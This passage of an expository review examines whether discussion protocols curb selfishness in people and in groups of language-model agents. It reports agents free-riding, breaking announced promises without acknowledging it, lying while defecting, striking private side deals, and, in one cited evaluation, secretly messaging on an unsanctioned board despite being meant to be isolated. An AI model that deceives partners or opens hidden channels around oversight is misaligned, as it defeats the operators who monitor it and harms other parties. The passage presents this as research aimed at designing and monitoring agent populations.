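Without the null result on collective action, the new public goods could easily have been mistaken for evidence of cooperation. A village with a grant can build a well or a school even if its residents are no more willing to contribute than before. To find out whether people have changed, researchers have to look at tasks the programme doesn't pay for.

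Researchers also have to decide in advance which tasks count. Casey and her co-authors wrote a pre-analysis plan, a list of outcomes and tests that researchers fix before they see the data. They report that without it they could have selected results to support either a favourable or an unfavourable conclusion about the aid, and that both would have been wrong. The risk is high in this field because a survey about trust, meetings and cooperation can easily contain a hundred questions, and about five of them will reach significance at the 5 percent level by chance.

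The longer-term results were somewhat different. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (*Long-Run Effects of Aid*, 2023) returned to the villages 11 years after the launch and found large and lasting gains in public goods, but only modest positive effects on institutions. Habits of cooperation may take longer to form than a typical evaluation allows.

A programme in Sudan provides the clearest example of how questionnaires can suggest success when other measures show no effect. Avdeenko and Gilligan (2015) had villagers play games for money, much like those used in the laboratory, and also mapped their social networks. The estimated effect of the programme was zero on both measures, with enough precision to make a sizeable benefit unlikely. Yet when asked to look back, villagers in the programme described themselves as more cooperative and their communities as more united.

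People who have attended many meetings about cooperation know what the organisers hope to hear, and the villagers may have sincerely remembered the past as worse than it was. They may also have cooperated more in daily life because others would have disapproved if they hadn't, which private choices in a game would not pick up. Avdeenko and Gilligan's results do not rule out that explanation, but it would mean that the programme had changed social pressure rather than people's preferences.

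Satisfaction can mislead in the same way. Olken (2010) randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either at meetings of representatives or by direct vote. Residents who could vote were much more satisfied, thought the projects would benefit them more and said they were more willing to contribute, but the projects chosen were not very different. In Nairobi, by contrast, teams that talked until they agreed were more satisfied than teams that voted. The two results are compatible if people mainly value having a say, since everyone could speak in the Nairobi teams but only some residents attended the Indonesian meetings. Satisfaction doesn't show whether anyone in either study held back from taking more than their share.

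The most encouraging evidence comes from Liberia, where violent disputes over land were common. The United Nations and local organisations ran a campaign in randomly chosen rural communities to teach people to settle disputes through negotiation and mediation (in the everyday sense). Earlier work had found less violence and fewer unresolved disputes within a year. Hartman, Blair and Blattman (2021) found that, after three years, these communities still reported far fewer violent disputes than communities outside the campaign.

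These figures are also self-reported by residents, and people who have learned to disapprove of violence may report less of it. But a fight over a field is a specific event, so it is harder to reinterpret than one's own general helpfulness. The training also gave people a skill they could use in new disputes, whereas the lasting effect of one good meeting depends on participants' memory and goodwill.

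After the campaign, however, residents with political connections felt more secure in their property, while those with fewer connections felt less secure. One possible reason is that a dispute can end peacefully because the weaker side gives up its claim. Laboratory experimenters rarely see this because they usually assign roles by chance and prevent players from punishing each other after the session. Evaluators should check who ended up with the land as well as count settled disputes, because otherwise they may record a land grab as a successful mediation.

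### A checklist for claimed effects

Someone who reads that a forum or a training programme has made people less self-serving can ask five questions:

1. *Who is the comparison group?* The best one consists of people who also wanted to take part and missed out by chance. If the claim is about a particular procedure, some of them should have had an ordinary conversation instead.
2. *Did better conduct cost anything?* Look for money paid, work done or land given up, on a task the programme didn't fund. Stated intentions, satisfaction and trust don't count.
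3. *When did the researchers measure it?* A result from the last afternoon may not survive the journey home. There should be a later measurement, on a date and with outcomes that the researchers fixed beforehand.
4. *How many people were missing by then?* Suppose a forum had 50 members, 28 answer the final survey and 21 of those have kept a promise to contribute. The reported rate is 75 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 42 percent, if none of the missing members kept the promise, to 86 percent, if all of them did.
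5. *Who chose to attend?* Compare those who came with those who were invited, on past conduct as well as age and education. If the people with the most to gain from selfishness stayed away, the forum has not yet been tested on them.

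## Carrying the findings over to populations of artificial agents

People made the final decisions in all the experiments described so far, even where a program led the discussion or argued one side. But the members of a group can now be programs too. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and exchange messages, often on behalf of a person or a firm. Several agents might share a computing budget, divide up a job or negotiate a price, and each could free-ride, take too much or misreport to its owner's advantage.

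The designer of a population of agents could copy a protocol that restrains self-interest in people, but it will restrain agents only if whatever makes it work in people is also present in agents. The designer therefore needs to know why agents behave as they do in these games, as well as how much they cooperate.

### Agents in the public goods game

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest a shared resource. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller models consistently exhausted the resource.

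Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied contributions to a shared pot rather than harvesting, in a game adapted from a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk and co-authors. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups. Each group had its own pot, which the simulation multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The agents could not talk, and their prompts contained the rules but no goal.

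| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

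The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's written explanations included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Most figures are averages of five runs, but those for o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini come from one run each. Llama contributed as much as people but used the sanctions differently. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished.

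Newer models don't divide so neatly. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four social dilemmas once each, and all six defected every time, whether or not they were reasoning models. But in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), most of the five models paid into a shared pot even when nobody could benefit. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since the agents in *CoopEval* were given selfish goals, while the standard prompt in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* specified no goal.

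### Paying the same whatever the stakes

In Huynh's game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability *p*. A group that pays nothing can expect to keep 40 × (1 − *p*) per player, and a group that splits the target equally keeps 20 per player. Paying is therefore best for the group only if *p* is above one half, and it gains the group nothing when *p* is zero.

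Huynh and colleagues ran a total of 3,950 games. The table shows the results of games among six copies of the same model. The third column comes from games with a reworded prompt, which stated that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

| Model | Paid when *p* = 0 | Paid when *p* = 0, selfish goal stated | Games reaching the target, all risk levels | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
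|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 80% |

Gemini's and Grok's groups reached the target equally often, but Grok's kept paying long after they had reached it and lost four fifths of what they could have had. Qwen's agents usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so their groups just missed the target.

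Four of the models paid about an equal share of the target at every risk level above zero. People in the original experiment responded to the stakes, with groups reaching the target in half of their games at a risk of 90 percent and in none at 10 percent. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the models' behaviour, because Claude, Gemini and GPT paid about the same at low risk as at high risk even though they mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked them separately which strategy earned more at each risk level. When the prompt stated the selfish goal, GPT-5.6 Luna paid 7.7 units at a risk of 10 percent and 20.1 at 90 percent, but the other four models still did not respond much to the size of the risk.

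A discussion could bring every agent to the right conclusion without changing what any of them does. Designers can also learn little about mixed groups by testing copies of one model. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target every time, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. When members split the target exactly equally, the group misses it if even one of them skips a payment.

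### The same total for different reasons

Llama's contributions in the public goods game looked human, but this does not establish that whatever works on people will work on Llama. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference directly in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They took a large experiment in which people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, and replaced the people with agents, keeping the networks and the payoffs the same.

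The experimenters first compared nine models on one network and picked a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to the human figures. The table compares agents using this model with people. In two of the four versions of the experiment, the experimenters reshuffled the neighbours every round. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates.

| Network | People: average (spread) | Agents: average (spread) |
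|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Regular grid, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents' averages were fairly close to the human ones, and cooperation in both groups fell early and then levelled off. Some of that agreement comes from having chosen the best match out of nine. The agents varied much less than people in three of the four versions, and they reacted differently to their neighbours. On the regular grid with fixed neighbours, the trend among agents that had just defected was the opposite of the human trend. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random improved the match on some measures but did not correct these reactions.

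The distinction matters because a protocol acts on the reasons for cooperation, not on the total amount. Suppose two populations each cooperate 40 percent of the time. In the first, 40 of every 100 members always cooperate and the other 60 never do. In the second, every member cooperates with a probability of 40 percent. Talking before the game can help the first population a good deal, because cooperators can identify one another. It can't help the second in this way, because all its members are equally likely to cooperate. An experimenter who compared only the totals would expect the same benefit in both.

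### Imitating whoever earns the most

People and firms choose which agents to use, and they will probably copy others whose agents do well. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this with three models. They had each model write strategies for three games, under instructions to act either for the group or for itself, and then turn each strategy into code. The programs played 20 rounds at a time and could not communicate. Each of 512 simulated users picked a model and an instruction, and tended to copy users who had earned more.

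| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users choosing the group-minded instruction, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare is scored from 0 percent for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games and most of the possible gains disappeared. In the public goods game, group size is only part of the reason. The pot always returned twice what the group put in, so each contributed unit returned half a unit to its contributor in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. Members of the larger groups therefore also had a stronger incentive not to contribute.

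Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six agents and varied the size of the population instead. Their result seems to be the opposite of the earlier one, but the two are compatible. When the population was a single group, imitation favoured the model that contributed least. When they drew groups at random from 30 agents, and the risk was moderate or high, imitation favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share. Within a group, whoever contributes less always earns more, but members of a successful group can earn more than members of a failed one. Imitators can notice this only if there are several groups to compare, so small groups within a large population are the safer arrangement.

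### What talking adds

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) compared agents that could post messages with agents that could not. The researchers placed 225 copies of a model in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. An agent scored highest, at 1, in a neighbourhood that was exactly half full, and its score fell more in emptier neighbourhoods than in fuller ones. The total score was highest when each neighbourhood held 25 agents.

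Selfish moves prevent this. Suppose an agent leaves a neighbourhood of 20 for one of 30. Its score rises from 0.80 to 0.88, but the 19 agents it leaves behind lose 0.04 each and its 30 new neighbours lose 0.02 each, so the population has a net loss of 1.28. The prompt told agents to consider both their own score and the total. In half the conditions, they could also post anonymous messages on a shared board and "like" others' messages. The less popular half of the messages disappeared after every step.

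| Model | Total score as a share of the best, no board | With board | Moves that helped the total but not the mover, no board | With board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 85.6% | 93.4% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 85.6% | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 100% | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53.8% | 63.6% |

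Li and colleagues describe the board as a powerful catalyst for altruism in the more selfish models. Their figures support this for o1-mini and partly for Qwen. With o3-mini, the share of moves that harmed the total without hurting the mover fell from 54.5 to 33.9 percent, but the total barely changed. With DeepSeek-V3.1, moves that harmed both the mover and the total rose from 3.1 to 36.2 percent. Three models reached the best possible total without any messages, so the board could not raise their totals.

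Other tests report larger gains. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), average cooperation across six models rose from 59 percent in silence to 92 percent when agents could write publicly. That gain of 33 percentage points is close to the 40 seen in people who can meet and talk. Cooperation rose from 4.5 to 95 percent for Grok but reached only 62 percent for Qwen, which often lied while defecting. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a single word raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent in groups of four different models. But that game was a stag hunt, in which cooperating is every player's best choice as long as the others cooperate too, so agents only needed to know what to expect from each other and did not have to resist a temptation to defect.

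Agents can also make bad arguments when they talk. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), public messages made war less common overall, but in one game a GPT-5 agent answered a cooperative proposal by announcing that attacking gave a higher payoff whatever the others did.

Two of these studies vary how agents talk as well as whether they can. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, average cooperation was 70 percent when agents could write only in private, but Gemini's was 31.5 percent, down from 55.5 percent when agents could not communicate. Private messages let agents make side deals, much as private chats let people bargain for a place in a majority. *DPBench* (2026) varied the number of rounds of messages. Without messages, five Gemini agents that needed the same resources at the same moment blocked one another in 90 percent of 30 runs. One round of messages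 did not eliminate the blockages, but three rounds did. Agents can learn in one round that their plans clash, but they need another to agree on who gives way.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

Testing a facilitator or a confidential mediator would also require a comparison with an ordinary conversation of the same length, which none of the tests described here includes. The closest is Tewolde and colleagues' comparison of four ways to support cooperation: repeated play with the same partner, a record of each agent's past conduct, a mediator, and contracts under which agents pay each other depending on what they do. They compared all four with the unmodified game, not with ordinary conversation.

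Their mediator differs from the one in the New York experiment, which heard confidential reports and recommended a division. This one acts for any agent that delegates its decision, under a plan that everyone can read beforehand. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the mediator's plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. One player's payoffs are then these:

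| Player's choice | Partner delegates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and earns more if the partner also delegates. Neither player has to trust the other, because neither can promise to cooperate and then defect. The players also have no private facts to lie about, and such lying was the main difficulty in New York.

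Any of the four arrangements can in theory sustain an outcome better for everyone than the usual one, but contracts and mediation worked best in practice. Cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners changed. Imitating high earners increased cooperation under these arrangements because cooperating was now profitable, whereas in Willis's simulation imitation reduced it.

Most research on debate among models was not designed to study self-interest. Du and colleagues (2023), for instance, used multi-agent debate to try to improve factual accuracy and reasoning. An agent that argues honestly when it has nothing to gain may argue differently when its owner's money is at stake.

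### Which conditions carry over

Because there are few direct tests, the case for transferring a protocol depends largely on whether agents meet the conditions under which it worked for people.

| Condition | Human result that depends on it | Evidence for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort at lying or breaking a promise | Talk reduces free-riding; committee members report honestly | Contradicted for assigned promises; mixed for an agent's own statements |
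| Reading a partner's character | Strangers cooperate after a short conversation | Untested |
| Limited strategic reasoning | Few members look for the profitable lie | Supported for some models, contradicted for others |
| Independent voices | Several members know more than one | Contradicted for copies of one model |
| Scarce time to talk | Results come from short conversations | Contradicted, unless the designer sets a limit |
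| Lasting identity and reputation | Groups can respond to broken agreements | Untested outside games that guarantee it |
| No hidden channel | Rules on who may speak to whom have an effect | Contradicted |
| A judge who can follow the argument | Debate improves decisions | Supported for people who can check quotations, contradicted for weaker AI judges |

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine models a public announcement, such as a promise to contribute 5 tokens, and showed it the other players' announcements. The model then chose its action in private. Across six games, models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases. In games with only two options, they did so in more than 70 percent of the cases where they could gain from it. In their written reasoning, the models mostly did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

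In Amsterdam, by contrast, most people kept their promises. The comparison is unfair to the models because any broken promise counted as a lie, even one that helped the group, and because the models had not made the promises themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that an agent that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That doesn't follow if people keep promises because they chose to make them, and the high cooperation after public messages suggests that agents often do act on their own words. *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses a more suitable design, in which agents make their own promises in repeated games and a private planning stage separates planned lies from changes of mind. None of these tests measured the honesty of committee members, since none gave agents private clues to report before a vote.

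In Amsterdam, about three quarters of the gain from talking seemed to come from recognising cooperators. Artificial agents also respond to what their partners have done. In Huynh's games with partners that followed a fixed script, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in what four of the models paid. But an agent can recognise a cooperator from conversation only if the conversation reveals something stable about that partner. With neutral wording and no risk, Claude Haiku paid 18 units, and adding one statement about its goal reduced this to 0.3. If partners can't see an agent's instructions, its friendly manner is poor evidence of what it will do.

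**Strategic reasoning.** In Bonn, only a minority of committee members looked for profitable lies. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found even less strategic thinking in the Qwen 2.5 models. In a ten-round public goods game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The largest model generally kept contributing even when told it was the last round. However, Teo cites a larger 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which models did stop cooperating in the last round. Tewolde's agents also justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest and strategic calculation.

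If agents are honest only because they don't reason strategically, their honesty could therefore disappear when an operator upgrades the model. It could also disappear in every agent at once. A committee of three people usually has at least one honest member, but three copies of a model with the same instructions are likely to be all strategic or all honest.

Copies of a model also add less information than independent agents would. If three people are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78 percent of the time, whereas three copies that always make the same mistake stay at 70 percent. Teo found that making a model's output more random widened the spread of its choices but did not produce the mixture of ways of reasoning found among people. Combining models with different settings came closer, raising the relative spread from 0.109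 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Copies may also coordinate more easily. In the stag hunt, groups made up of two pairs from the same model families cooperated 52 percent of the time without communicating, while groups of four different models never did. This coordination helps the group, but it could harm outsiders if the group is fixing prices.

People in these experiments often talked for only a few minutes, whereas agents can easily exchange hundreds of messages. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had to prompt its agents to write as briefly as people do. People in the original chats wrote about 7 words per message, so the prompts set a similar target and, in one study, warned against long monologues. Extra rounds helped the agents in *DPBench*, where nobody gained from a clash, but more talk may be harmful when interests conflict. Among people, lying became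 more common over repeated rounds in the Hamburg committees, and competing advisers exaggerated more with practice.

A village meeting works partly because members will recognise one another next year. Artificial agents may be harder to recognise, because an operator can restart an agent, rename it or replace the model behind it. In Tewolde's experiment, the record of past conduct worked only because the simulation reliably attached it to the right player, and even then it was less effective than contracts or mediation. A real system would need a way to tie the record to the agent's owner, so that renaming the agent does not erase it.

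Laboratories can seat people in separate cubicles and control what passes between them, but artificial agents may find hidden channels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another in an evaluation that July had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. A ban on private caucuses, or a mediator that controls what each side learns, is useless if the members can talk elsewhere. A debate also fails as a check if the two advocates can agree beforehand on what to leave out.

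People judged debates between language models well when software confirmed the quotations. Using an AI model as the judge would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues report that weaker AI models, unlike people, did not correct their judgements through debate.

### Where programs have an advantage

Some protocols are also easier to use with agents than with people. The human mediators in New York walked away less often than the theory requires because they were too lenient. A program can follow its rule every time, and everyone involved can read the code beforehand.

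That solves the mediator's side of the problem but not the parties'. In New York, just a few lies made fighting slightly more profitable than accepting an even split. People mostly accepted anyway, but an agent that maximised its payoff exactly would fight. Sturdier rules that clearly reward honesty and acceptance therefore matter even more for capable agents.

Operators can also inspect agents in ways that nobody could inspect a committee. They can log every message on the official channels and compare it with what the agent then did. Willis and colleagues had models write their strategies as code before playing. In a four-player game of seven rounds, an agent can face 5,461 histories of how many of the others cooperated, and the researchers ran every strategy on all of them. With this kind of test, an operator could reject a strategy that turns selfish in the last round before deploying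 it. Testing in advance works less well for agents that decide afresh at each step, and logs do not cover channels the operator doesn't know about.

Protocols are also easier to test on artificial agents. The largest human experiments in earlier sections took months to gather a few hundred groups, while Huynh's team could run thousands of games and change one sentence of the prompt at a time. But the results apply only to the model and wording tested. Grok paid about 35 units under the standard prompt and about 21 under a rewording that kept the same rules. A protocol that passes should be tested again whenever the operator changes the model or the instructions.

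The missing experiment would be easy to run. Agents would play a game in which they can enrich their owners at the group's expense, with no communication, unstructured discussion or structured discussion. The models and instructions would be the same in all three conditions. The experimenter could then repeat the game with different models in one group, with reworded prompts, and with an outsider who pays for whatever the agents agree on.
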